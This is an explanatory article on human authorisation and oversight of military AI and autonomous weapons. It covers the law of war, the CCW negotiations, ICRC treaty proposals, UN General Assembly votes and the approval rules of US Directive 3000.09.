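# Human authorisation and oversight of military AI: legal exemptions, national rules and verification

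## Military AI, human authorisation and the law of war

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use for work that would otherwise need human perception or judgement, such as recognising objects in images, sorting intelligence or steering a vehicle. Much of it has little to do with using weapons. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, 2025), a study from the UN's disarmament research institute, lists logistics, training and office work alongside command, intelligence and autonomous drones. The dispute over human authorisation concerns the narrower set of uses that help decide whom or what an armed force attacks. Governments disagree about which of those decisions a person must make, and about who may check that a person made them.

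### Drones, autonomous weapons and decision support

A remotely piloted drone is an aircraft whose pilot sits somewhere else. For example, a soldier watches the video from a quadcopter, picks out a truck and drops a grenade on it. The soldier chooses both the target and when to attack it.

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. UN texts use the term "lethal autonomous weapon systems", or LAWS. One example is the Israeli Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s that detects enemy radar emitters and destroys them. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an analysis from July 2026, counts it as arguably autonomous under the American definition. Whoever launches such a weapon knows what type of target it will hit, but may not know which specific target, or when or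 where. The Turkish outlet A News makes this point in a November 2026 explainer and adds that an autonomous weapon need not use AI.

A decision-support system is software that proposes, ranks or analyses targets or plans while a human formally decides. For example, a program might search hours of surveillance video and produce a list of likely rocket launchers for an intelligence officer, with the most likely first. The program is not connected to a weapon, and nothing happens until somebody acts on the list.

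Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on its operator's orders as well as its engineering. The American company Anduril sells a drone, the Altius, that can run a whole mission by itself while an operator supervises. Just Security, citing a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, reports that in practice the operator still makes the final decision on each target. The same drone would be an autonomous weapon under different orders, and an outsider may not be able to tell which orders applied. A 2021 UN report described Turkish Kargu-2 drones hunting retreating forces in Libya. Some analysts concluded that the drones had acted autonomously, which the manufacturer disputes.

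States have not agreed on a definition either. Many descriptions of an autonomous weapon say that it identifies possible targets, selects one and engages it. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, report that India, Japan and Singapore want the definition to cover only weapons that do all three, because a looser wording might include guided missiles. A larger group, including New Zealand, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, thinks that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that adding "identify" would narrow the talks too much. The definition they choose will determine which weapons any new rule would cover.

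### A strike, step by step

An article in Just Security tests the American definitions on a simple case. Aerial reconnaissance spots a formation of enemy tanks, and a brigade sends a swarm of drones to strike it. An army with current software could run that attack roughly as follows.

1. Detection: software flags vehicle shapes in the reconnaissance video, and a person can decide whether they deserve a closer look.
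2. Identification: software labels the shapes as tanks and attaches a confidence score. An analyst can accept the label, reject it or ask for a second sensor.
3. Tracking: software keeps the position of each tank up to date. People have little to decide here, though someone can call off the attack if the track breaks.
4. Planning: software ranks the formation against other possible targets and proposes a weapon and a route. A commander, ideally with a legal adviser, can weigh what else stands nearby.
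5. Attack: either an operator confirms each tank, or the drones pick their own and dive.
6. Damage assessment: software compares images from before and after. A person can decide whether to strike again, and whether to report that something went wrong.

When drones carry out the attack on their own, a commander still makes the choice to strike, but makes it earlier and from older information. In Just Security's case, the reconnaissance is twenty minutes old when the brigade launches the swarm, and by the time the drones arrive the tanks have scattered to find cover.

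### Three meanings of "authorisation"

Officials use the word "authorisation" for at least three decisions, which different people may take years, hours or seconds before a weapon goes off.

One form of authorisation is the approval of a weapon for service. In the United States, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, governs this approval and covers weapons from design and testing through to use. (The department has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains.) The department issued the directive in 2012 and reissued it in 2023, and the White House ordered another update in June 2026. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS before the 2023 reissue, describes the core of the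 procedure, in which anyone in the department who proposes to develop an autonomous weapon must either pass a demanding review by senior officials or qualify for an exemption. Those officials judge a type of weapon rather than its use against a particular enemy.

Another form of authorisation is the approval of a mission and its rules. A commander decides that a unit may use the weapon in a certain area, for a certain time, against a certain kind of target, under rules of engagement, the orders that state when soldiers may use force. Higher policy can set some of these limits in advance. The Department of Defense directive that preceded the 2023 version allowed autonomous weapons under human supervision to defend bases and crewed vehicles against very fast or numerous attacks, but not to select people as targets.

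The last is approval of an individual attack, given by a person who has considered the specific target at the time. The Altius operator's final decision is an example.

A government can speed up the legal review of a weapon without changing the rules on its use. In September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed a memo to get counter-drone weapons to troops faster. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, the memo gives lawyers ten days to review such a weapon once they have the information they need, and does not change the existing rules on operational use. A unit may therefore receive the weapon sooner without gaining any more freedom to fire it.

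The drone swarm shows how separate these decisions can be. Suppose the department has cleared the drones for service and the brigade's commander has approved the strike on the tank formation. The tanks scatter, and the drones search for them one by one. The weapon and the mission have both been approved, but no person approves the attack on any particular tank, so a human can have authorised the strike even though nobody looked at what the weapon hit. It is also uncertain whether the swarm counts as autonomous under the American definitions. A "semi-autonomous" weapon may engage a specific group of targets that an operator has selected, and the department gives a particular formation of enemy tanks as an example. According to Just Security, it is unclear whether the formation is still the same group after it has broken up.

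### In, on and out of the loop

Much of the public debate uses a different set of labels. A human is "in the loop" if the system cannot attack until that person approves the target. A human is "on the loop" if the system attacks by itself but the person watches and can stop it. "Out of the loop" means that nobody supervises the weapon or can step in once it is active.

A US Department of Defense directive requires autonomous weapons to be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level depends on the weapon and the setting, and American diplomats have defended the vagueness as deliberate. American policy does not require a human in the loop, although politicians and officials often claim that it does. Horowitz (2025), who was the Pentagon official in charge of the directive when the department revised it,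 calls this supposed requirement a myth in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

The loop labels are a poor guide to the quality of a decision, because they describe only where a person stands in the sequence. The person's time, information and power to refuse matter more. An operator who has eight seconds to judge a box on a screen marked "tank, 94%" is in the loop, and so is one who has watched the same vehicle for an hour. A commander who sends a Harpy towards a lone military radar in an empty desert is out of the loop after launch, but may well have made a better-informed choice than the operator with eight seconds. With decision-support systems, a human is always formally in the loop, but the software may have chosen everything that the human sees. People also tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, which psychologists call automation bias.

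### What the law of war requires

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to new weapons as well as old ones. Three of its rules govern every attack. Distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell combatants from civilians, and military objectives from civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precaution requires attackers to take feasible steps to spare civilians: verifying the target, choosing the weapon and timing carefully, and calling off an attack once it becomes apparent that it would break the other rules.

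Under these rules, each of the scattered enemy tanks is a lawful target, but its crew are not once they have climbed out with their hands up. If the driver has parked beside an occupied block of flats, someone has to weigh the value of destroying the tank against the expected harm to the people inside, and weigh it again if a bus pulls up during the drone's approach. Software can recognise the shape of a tank, but deciding whether the expected harm is excessive is a different sort of task. Human Rights Watch (2019), which campaigns for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, argued that such weapons would lack the judgement to do this in changing situations that nobody foresaw. Persi Paoli and colleagues also see a possible benefit, since AI could give commanders more detailed assessments of proportionality before they decide. The two claims are compatible, because a commander could use a tool's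 estimate of how many people are in the flats and still make the judgement.

The law also holds commanders responsible for their subordinates' war crimes if they knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. This doctrine, called command responsibility, assumes that the subordinate is capable of committing a crime, which a drone is not. For this reason, Human Rights Watch warned of a gap in individual criminal responsibility. The gap is limited, because a commander who knowingly orders an unlawful attack is guilty of giving the order, whatever carries it out. Responsibility is harder to assign when nobody intended the unlawful attack, as when a swarm mistakes a row of tractors for the missing tanks.

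Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also obliges each party that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This weapons review takes place when a weapon is being approved for service, long before any battle. The lawyers assess what the weapon can do in the conditions they foresee, and have no say in individual strikes. The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own rules, including the reviews that Hegseth's memo speeds up.

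### The weapons convention and its experts

Governments have debated these issues mainly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The 1980 treaty restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its detailed rules are in separate protocols on subjects including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and a treaty on autonomous weapons could become another protocol.

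The CCW has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so a single country can block a decision, as Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* explains. Because a large majority cannot outvote the states that build the most advanced weapons, those states have less reason to walk out, and drafters have reason to choose wording that each state can interpret in its own way.

Since 2017 a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), made up of government delegations, has done the detailed work on autonomous weapons. The group discusses, drafts and recommends by consensus, but it cannot make law. Its best-known product is a list of eleven guiding principles, which the parties endorsed in the CCW Meeting of the High Contracting Parties' *Final report* (2019). According to the list, IHL applies fully to autonomous weapons, and states must use them within a responsible chain of human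 command. The principle that diplomats quote most is that "human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons systems must be retained", on the grounds that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine.

That sentence keeps humans responsible for decisions but does not state that a human must approve each attack, so a government that launches the tank-hunting swarm can still accept it. A companion principle, which the experts added in 2019, covers how humans and machines should interact, but it mostly lists factors to consider. The campaign group Article 36 (2019) welcomed it "only as a placeholder for more substantial work elsewhere". Delegations already disagreed that year despite the common wording. In a summary of its discussions, the CCW Group of Governmental Experts (2019) recorded that many delegations held that only humans can comply with IHL, while others were content with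 existing law.

The experts have since worked towards a compromise phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which lets the required human role vary with the circumstances of use. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the parties gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument, without deciding whether it would be legally binding.

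Whatever form that instrument takes, it will have to address three questions: which military uses are exempt from the rules that govern other AI, what a person must know and be able to do for oversight to be more than a formality, and whether anyone else can check a government's claim that a human made the decision.

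## The case for a binding treaty that requires human control

Most governments say they want a treaty on autonomous weapons. *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a briefing from Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, counts 130 of them. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), whose mandate includes promoting the law of war, also want a treaty. In 2023 Guterres and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, asked governments to conclude one by 2026 (UN News, *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems*), but governments have missed that date.

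Supporters of a treaty give different reasons for it. The ICRC argues mostly from rules that already bind armies, and it does not want to ban every autonomous weapon. Campaigners put more weight on ethics. Together they make four arguments, which justify rather different treaties.

### Proportionality needs a judgement in context

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) sets out the fullest legal version of this case. The premises and conclusion below summarise its argument.

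1. Proportionality requires the people who plan or launch an attack to judge the expected civilian harm against the military advantage.
2. Both the harm and the advantage depend on the target, the place and the moment.
3. A person who activates an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will strike, or where or when.
4. Therefore that person can make the judgement only if strict limits keep the possible strikes few enough, and alike enough, to assess beforehand.

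The ICRC holds that an attack begins when a human activates the weapon, because no human has to act after that. The commander must therefore assess every strike the weapon might make while it is active. If the brigade from the previous section lets its drones hunt the scattered tanks for an hour across a district of flats, the commander needs a defensible assessment of every street there. A ten-minute search over an empty plain would be far easier to assess.

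Loitering drones circle until they find a target. If a commander sends them against the radars of a single air-defence network, the ICRC does allow the commander to count each radar's value to the whole operation. Unrelated targets that the drones happen to find need separate assessments.

An obvious objection to requiring human control is that humans are bad at it, because soldiers get tired and frightened and misread screens. According to Bruun and colleagues, states that answered a UN consultation on military AI listed better precision and a lower chance of error than humans among its benefits. If a drone mistakes fewer buses for tanks than a pilot does, more people will die if the pilot is required.

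In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the ICRC answered claims of this kind by saying that today's most technologically sophisticated wars have brought widespread devastation and no better outcomes for civilians. That does not really meet the objection, because humans ordered the strikes in those wars, and an army can flatten a city with precise weapons if it wants to. The ICRC's legal paper offers material for a better reply. Engineers can test whether software correctly identifies a bus, because that is a question of fact, but there is no agreed answer for testing whether it correctly judges ten civilian deaths to be excessive for one tank. The ICRC describes such legal assessments as partly a matter of values, which nobody can reduce entirely to a formula. A good record at recognising tanks would therefore be a reason to let software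 recognise tanks, but a person would still have to judge whether the expected deaths were excessive.

The objection still holds where there is little to weigh, such as when a ship's gun shoots down a missile over open sea. The ICRC's own proposals would allow that use.

### Nobody can limit effects they cannot foresee

This argument is about the weapon's behaviour more than its surroundings.

1. The law of war prohibits weapons that a user cannot direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects a user cannot limit as the law requires.
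2. Nobody can direct a weapon, or limit its effects, without being able to foresee roughly what it will do.
3. Some autonomous weapons are too opaque or too changeable for their users to foresee this.
4. Therefore using those weapons is unlawful.

The ICRC compares their use to "blind firing". It is most worried about systems that keep learning after launch, and about complex swarms, whose collective behaviour may not be predictable from any single drone's programming.

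However, armies have never known exactly what their weapons would do. Artillery shells scatter, so gunners rely on probabilities. If tests show that a drone picks the wrong vehicle once in a thousand attacks, it is hard to see why its user must also understand the software. The ICRC accepts that forecasts for complex swarms would have to be probabilistic. It doubts that a commander could direct or limit an attack on that basis, but does not explain why probabilities are good enough for artillery and not for swarms.

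Its comparison with guided bombs suggests an explanation. A commander needs to know whether a bomb steers by GPS or by laser, because the enemy can defeat GPS with false signals and a laser with smoke. The commander needs to know about a drone's sensors and software for the same reason. A shell scatters on the battlefield much as it did on the test range, but image-recognition software may fail far more often once the enemy puts out decoys or parks its tanks under nets. The figure of one in a thousand applies to the vehicles in the test, and a commander who knows only that figure cannot tell when it no longer holds.

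Even so, the argument is fairly narrow. The Harpy homes in on radar emissions, and its user can easily understand how it picks targets. Better testing might also make some swarms predictable enough. The ICRC believes that truly unpredictable weapons are already illegal, but it still wants a treaty because governments disagree about which limits follow from existing law. A treaty would give commanders and manufacturers one agreed set of limits. That agreement will be hard to reach. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the experts' final text of September 2026 left out predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and it blames states including Russia and the United States for weakening the text.

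### Nobody decided on the attack

In a joint appeal in August 2026, Guterres and Spoljaric warned of a world in which responsibility for errors and violations "becomes harder to establish". The ICRC's legal paper does not address accountability, so the accountability argument comes more from Human Rights Watch, which has long warned of a gap in criminal responsibility.

1. Criminal courts mostly punish people for harm that they intended or for risks that they knew they were taking.
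2. An autonomous weapon can make an unlawful attack on a target that nobody chose and nobody expected it to choose.
3. A court cannot punish a machine.
4. Therefore some unlawful attacks will leave nobody to punish.

The ICRC itself supplies one of the best objections by insisting that a human always decides to launch the weapon and carry out the attack, and remains accountable for judging whether the attack is lawful. The supposed gap is not new either. Soldiers with ordinary rifles kill civilians by honest mistake in every war, and courts do not usually treat this as a war crime. The soldiers' government can still owe reparation if the attack broke the law.

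Supporters can reply that autonomy spreads the blame among more people and gives each of them a better excuse. Suppose the swarm burns a row of tractors. The commander relied on the test results, the manufacturer never promised that the drones could tell a tank from a tractor, and the lawyers approved the drones for use in open country. A prosecutor would have to prove that one of these people knew the drones could not reliably tell tanks from tractors.

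A treaty could make prosecution easier. If it limited searches to thirty minutes and prohibited them over farmland, a commander who sent a swarm to search farms for two hours would have broken a clear rule, regardless of what anyone knew about the software. The need to hold someone responsible is therefore a better argument for detailed limits than for a ban.

### Dignity

The last argument would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake. Guterres and Spoljaric speak of a "moral red line", which they identify as machines targeting humans autonomously. In a joint statement with Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, published by Human Rights Watch (2026) just before the November conference, the director of Stop Killer Robots warned that autonomous weapons could reshape war in ways that undermine human dignity. These statements mostly assert the point. Spelled out, the reasoning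 is something like this:

1. To treat people with respect, even as enemies, one must not have them killed unless a human being has decided that they should die.
2. An autonomous weapon aimed at people kills whoever matches its target profile, the pattern of shape, heat or movement that triggers it, and no human decides about that person.
3. Therefore the weapon wrongs the people it kills, including soldiers whom the enemy could lawfully have shot.

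Yet the law permits many killings in which nobody considers the victim as a person. A gun crew can shell a set of map coordinates without ever learning who was there, and an air force can bomb a barracks full of sleeping conscripts. It is not clear that the conscripts' deaths would be any worse if a sensor had triggered the bomb's release. And if a machine killed fewer bystanders, the dignity of those spared should count as well.

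A defender of the treaty can answer that the commander of the gun crew decided to shell those people, there and then, and can be asked why. A commander who uses an autonomous weapon chooses a category of target, and a sensor selects the person. The difference is real but small, because the gun crew's commander may know almost nothing more about the targets than the other commander does.

Supporters have a stronger argument from precedent. In 1995 the parties to the CCW banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, although armies may lawfully kill the same soldiers. States can therefore ban a way of harming combatants without showing that it is worse than the lawful alternatives. Whether they should do so here depends on the premise about respect, which weapons tests cannot settle.

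### A ban on some weapons and limits on the rest

Most supporters favour a two-tier treaty, which would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate all the others. Two-tier proposals vary widely in strength. Bruun and colleagues describe one version as gaining support among the experts. It would ban weapons that nobody can use in compliance with the law of war. Those weapons are already illegal, so this ban would mainly confirm existing law.

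The ICRC wants to ban two specific types: weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and weapons that target people directly. For all the others it wants limits on:

- the types of target
- how long, how widely and on what scale the weapon operates
- the situations of use, which would exclude any place where civilians or civilian objects are present

A person would also have to supervise the weapon and be able to switch it off in time. Where that is impossible, the weapon would have to destroy or disable itself.

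The draft that the experts discussed in August 2026 did not ban targeting people or limit the types of target. Earlier drafts had limited the types of target. The ICRC called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), but asked for two additions.

One proposed ban would cover the development and use of any system triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of a person, or whose target profile represents people. The wording resembles the definition of an anti-personnel mine. Because the ban depends on what triggers the weapon rather than who it kills, it would cover a drone that recognises soldiers but not one that recognises tanks, even though tanks have crews.

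The ICRC's main reason is that a person's legal status can change within seconds. Soldiers become protected when they surrender or when wounds leave them defenceless, and they have no single agreed way to show it. Some states, including France and Belgium, treat a white flag as surrender, while the United States and Canada regard it as a request to talk. A sensor may mistake a soldier putting down a rifle for one raising it. The ICRC adds that using such weapons in swarms could break the rule against leaving no survivors. It also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire the weapons once they existed.

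The other addition is a single line: "That the use of LAWS is restricted to military objectives by nature." Under the law of war, an object can become a lawful target in several ways. A tank or a warship is one by its nature. A hotel is a target only while troops are staying in it, and a bridge may become one because enemy forces are about to cross it. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers to the front and then goes back to its ordinary route. The bus might be a lawful target when someone programs a weapon to attack it, but no longer be one a few hours later.

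Together, the additions would allow the brigade to use its swarm against tanks in an empty desert, but not beside the block of flats, and never against the crews on foot. An army that faces tanks and warships would keep many uses for autonomous weapons, but one that fights insurgents in pickup trucks would keep hardly any, because a pickup is not a military objective by nature. The ICRC would regard that restriction as the purpose of the rule, since fleeing families drive the same trucks.

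The ICRC says that both additions fit current practice, in which armies mostly use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and ships, and it wants states to act before that changes. It cites blinding lasers, which the CCW's parties banned before their use had spread. That comparison may be too hopeful, because the ICRC itself describes autonomous weapons as "spreading fast" in an advocacy paper, and some of the main states developing them oppose binding rules.

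### The votes in New York

The UN General Assembly has voted every year since 2023 on autonomous weapons resolutions that Austria introduces with a group of other states. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes every member state, votes before the full Assembly does. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) gives the results for the first two years. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) gives the committee's 2025 vote, and the UN General Assembly's official record, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), documents the Assembly's adoption of resolution 80/57. The figures for October 2026 come from *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* in the Mexican newspaper Excélsior.

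| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly, December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | Human Rights Watch |
| Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Human Rights Watch |
| First Committee, November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Stop Killer Robots |
| Assembly, December 2025 (80/57) | 164 | 6 | 7 | UN General Assembly |
| First Committee, October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Excélsior |

A vote in favour did not always mean support for a treaty. In resolution 80/57 the Assembly only asked the CCW's parties to finish their draft "with a view to future negotiations", so a government could vote for it while hoping that negotiations would never begin. The 2026 text was stronger. The ICRC, in a statement quoted by A News, described it as a call by 163 states to negotiate an instrument. Seven more states voted for it in committee than had voted for the milder text a year earlier.

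The opposition is small but powerful. The United States voted in favour in 2024 but voted against in 2025, along with Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. All of them except Burundi did so again in October 2026. China abstained both times. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations told Excélsior that China's position is deliberately ambiguous, supporting a binding instrument "when conditions have matured".

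Fewer governments have said they are ready to start negotiating. In September 2025, 42 parties to the CCW said they were ready to negotiate an instrument, without specifying whether it should be binding. A year later Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations. Seventy of them were CCW parties, a majority of the 128. Stop Killer Robots notes that some of the states behind the 2025 declaration have a declared military interest in autonomous weapons. Ukraine, which is fighting a war with drones, was among the countries that supported or would have accepted a protocol in November 2026, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

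### A treaty without the military powers

A majority has little power in a body that decides by consensus, so supporters have looked for ways around the consensus rule. Stop Killer Robots points to Article 8 of the CCW, which lets any party propose a new protocol. If a majority of at least 65 parties agrees, the UN must convene a negotiating conference open to all states. By Human Rights Watch's count, supporters already have five more than they need. But a government that would negotiate alongside everyone else may not want to force a conference on the United States and Russia.

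The General Assembly could also start negotiations by a majority vote. Human Rights Watch favours the Assembly because every UN member can take part and because it could deal with matters the Geneva talks have neglected, such as human rights law.

The boldest option is to negotiate the treaty outside the UN, as governments did with landmines. The CCW's parties restricted mines in 1980 and tightened the rules in 1996. Most states still thought the rules were too weak, and in 1997 they banned anti-personnel mines in a separate treaty. A similar group banned cluster munitions in 2008. Willing states could use the same approach to write the ICRC's full proposals into the text, because opponents would not be there to remove them.

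However, the treaty would not bind its opponents. China, Russia and the United States never joined the landmine treaty or the cluster-munition treaty. Campaigners hope that a treaty will stigmatise a weapon even among countries that stay out. It would at least bind arms manufacturers in the countries that join. In 2025 the states that said they were ready to negotiate included France, Germany, Italy and Sweden, which all have large arms industries.

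Recent experience with landmines is discouraging, though. In March 2026 the Indian outlet ThePrint reported that European countries had been withdrawing from the landmine ban because of Russian threats. If governments will return to a weapon as crude as the mine when they feel threatened by a neighbour outside the treaty, they may be even less willing to give up autonomous weapons while Russia builds them. The ICRC's proposals would reduce this problem, since treaty members could still use autonomous weapons against incoming missiles, and against tanks where no civilians were present. But members would still have to accept that an enemy might use autonomous weapons to target their soldiers when they could not do the same.

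In 2025 most states still preferred to work through the CCW. After the November 2026 conference, InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reported that some observers and former military officials wanted governments to be ready to consider a process outside the CCW. The conference may have made such a process less likely for now. Bruun and colleagues found that governments held back in other forums while the experts' last mandate was running, and the new mandate gives them a reason to wait until 2028.

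## The case for relying on existing law and national approval rules

Governments that oppose a treaty on autonomous weapons argue that the law of war already binds the user of any weapon, and that each government can apply it through its own rules. *US and Russia resist binding rules on AI weapons* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Cyprus Mail, lists the United States, Russia and Israel among these governments. Military Times' *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (2026) reports that India and Turkey also prefer guidelines to a treaty.

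In a working paper of 4 November 2026, twelve days before the Geneva conference opened, the United States proposed that the experts spend five more years developing a non-binding instrument. The Bulgarian news site Vesti, relaying a Newsweek article, summarises the paper's arguments.

### The American case against a treaty

The United States considers a treaty unnecessary because the existing rules apply whatever technology a weapon contains. If a drone cannot tell tanks from buses, a commander who sends it into traffic already breaks the rule of distinction. In its paper, the United States also denies that anyone has shown autonomous weapons to be indiscriminate or excessively injurious, the CCW's usual grounds for restricting a weapon. The argument that existing law already applies is a good objection to the weakest version of the two-tier treaty, which would ban only weapons that are already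 illegal. It is less effective against the ICRC's proposals, whose specific limits are meant to settle the dispute over what the general rules imply.

The paper also claims that autonomy, used properly, can reduce the risk to civilians. Suppose a commander wants to destroy a rocket launcher, but the enemy is jamming the radio link that a drone pilot would need. The alternative to an autonomous drone may be a volley of artillery shells, which will land on the chosen coordinates even if the launcher has left and a school bus has arrived. A drone with good recognition software could detect that the launcher had gone and break off the attack. If a rule required a human to approve the final dive, the commander could not use the drone, because the jamming would block the approval, and would have to fall back on artillery.

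That is a real drawback, and supporters of a treaty tend to overlook it, but it depends on the software working where the commander uses it. The US paper bases its claim on state practice, and according to the ICRC, armies have mostly used autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and ships. A good record against missiles at sea is little evidence of how well a drone would find launchers in a town.

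The clearest example for opponents of a new treaty is missile defence. A missile flying at 700 metres a second covers 20 kilometres in under half a minute. Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's weapons unit, told AFP that warship crews supervise their missile defences without approving each shot (Head Topics, *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons*). If the law required them to approve every shot, their ship could be sunk. But Gisel considered the risks of such systems on the high seas fairly limited. The ICRC's proposals would allow them, so the example is an objection only to a badly drafted treaty that requires approval of every shot.

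The last American argument is that governments can adopt guidelines quickly and update them as technology changes, while a treaty would create a separate set of rules for the countries that ratify it. In 2023 the State Department made a related point, which Breaking Defense (2023) summarised as saying that a treaty would hobble useful and even life-saving systems in the countries that complied, and would ignore dangerous algorithms outside weapons. American policy has been fairly stable across administrations. A US official had already proposed a non-binding code of conduct in December 2021, as AFP reported in NDTV's *US Rejects "Killer Robots" Agreement; Proposes Code Of Conduct At UN*.

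The worry about compliance is serious, because a country that keeps its promises may face an enemy that does not. The claim about speed is harder to accept, because the government making it asked for five years to write guidelines, when the conference's chair had proposed two years to negotiate a binding protocol. A government can also loosen a guideline as quickly as it can tighten one. The law of war already has different rules for different countries, as the landmine treaty shows.

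It also matters whether the United States will accept guidelines that other governments offer. In February 2026, the United States and China both declined to sign a document on responsible military AI at an international summit on the subject, according to *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), a student research project for the UN's disarmament research institute.

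Russia shares the view that existing law is enough, but it has argued the point less openly. Reuters noted that Russia had not publicly stated its position before the November talks, and its visible objections there were procedural. On the opening day it blocked the agenda by demanding that observers speak only at the end of the session, and one of its representatives accused the European Union, an observer, of making politically motivated statements. No other state backed the demand, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. The United States lobbied on the substance, and Military Times reports that it formally approached at least six governments before the September talks for support on the draft text.

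The conference gave the United States less than it wanted. The experts received two years instead of five, and A News reports that they may recommend a binding protocol.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The United States can point to its own rule as evidence that a government can regulate these weapons without a treaty. The current public version, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons from design to use in war. It applies to both lethal and non-lethal force, although American diplomats insist on keeping the word "lethal" in the Geneva texts. China, India, Israel and Russia also insist on it, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, a campaigners' newsletter on the talks.

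The directive is best known for requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment". It does not define "appropriate", but it does set some practical requirements. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see what the system is doing and switch its functions on and off. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its users intended. If it cannot, it must stop or ask an operator for further input.

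Suppose the US Army wants a loitering munition that attacks vehicles. An operator will draw a box on a map, ten kilometres on each side, and launch the munition. It will circle for up to forty minutes, compare what its camera detects with a library of enemy armoured vehicles, and dive onto the first match.

The army first has to work out whether this weapon needs approval from senior officials. A semi-autonomous weapon would not need it, but this munition is autonomous because the operator has selected only a type of vehicle, and the directive does not count a general class of targets, such as a particular model of tank, as a specific group. The munition would still be autonomous if an operator watched the video and could call off the dive.

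The directive exempts some autonomous weapons from senior review and does not cover some other military systems. The table shows how these rules apply to the munition and several other cases.

| System | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Munition that hunts enemy armoured vehicles inside a box | Yes | It selects its own targets and is not used for local defence |
| Similar munition that can strike only a vehicle an operator has selected | No | It is semi-autonomous |
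| Supervised gun that shoots down missiles approaching a crewed ship | No | It defends a crewed vessel against objects in an urgent attack |
| Supervised weapon that protects a deployed uncrewed boat from drones | No | It defends a deployed uncrewed vessel against objects |
| Supervised gun that selects and shoots people approaching a base | Yes | The exemption for defending bases covers only attacks on objects |
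| Jammer that selects enemy radars by itself | No | It uses non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment |
| Software that attacks computer networks | Directive does not apply | Cyber capabilities are outside its scope |
| Stand-alone program that ranks targets for an analyst | Directive probably does not apply | The program is not itself a weapon system |

The directive thus requires senior approval for a weapon that selects people as targets but does not ban it, whereas the ICRC proposes a ban. The gap for target-ranking software also matters, because such software can influence many attacks without being connected to any weapon. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reports that Horowitz, speaking for the Pentagon, said other policies already covered cyber systems.

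Weapons exempt from senior review still have to meet the directive's requirements on design, testing and legal review. Officials should record why a weapon is exempt before formal development and again before fielding.

### From design to attack

The hunting munition has no exemption, so three officials must approve it before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second most senior military officer. They check whether the design allows for human judgement, whether the munition will stay within its box and its forty-minute limit, how the design accounts for the risk of hitting something else, and what safety features and testing are planned. Lawyers must complete a preliminary review before the officials give their approval.

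The officials might ask what happens if the enemy jams the munition's navigation and it can no longer determine whether it is inside the box. The directive requires it to end the attack or get input from an operator. If the enemy has also jammed the radio, the munition can only end the attack.

Formal development starts fairly late, after engineers have matured the technology and completed a preliminary design. The army can therefore do a good deal of early work before the three officials see the munition.

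The directive then calls for realistic trials against an enemy who adapts, so the army should test the munition against decoys, camouflage nets and jammers. Testers must look for unexpected behaviour and confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the software with new data. If engineers change the software after the munition enters service, they must check that the change has not weakened the munition's safety features.

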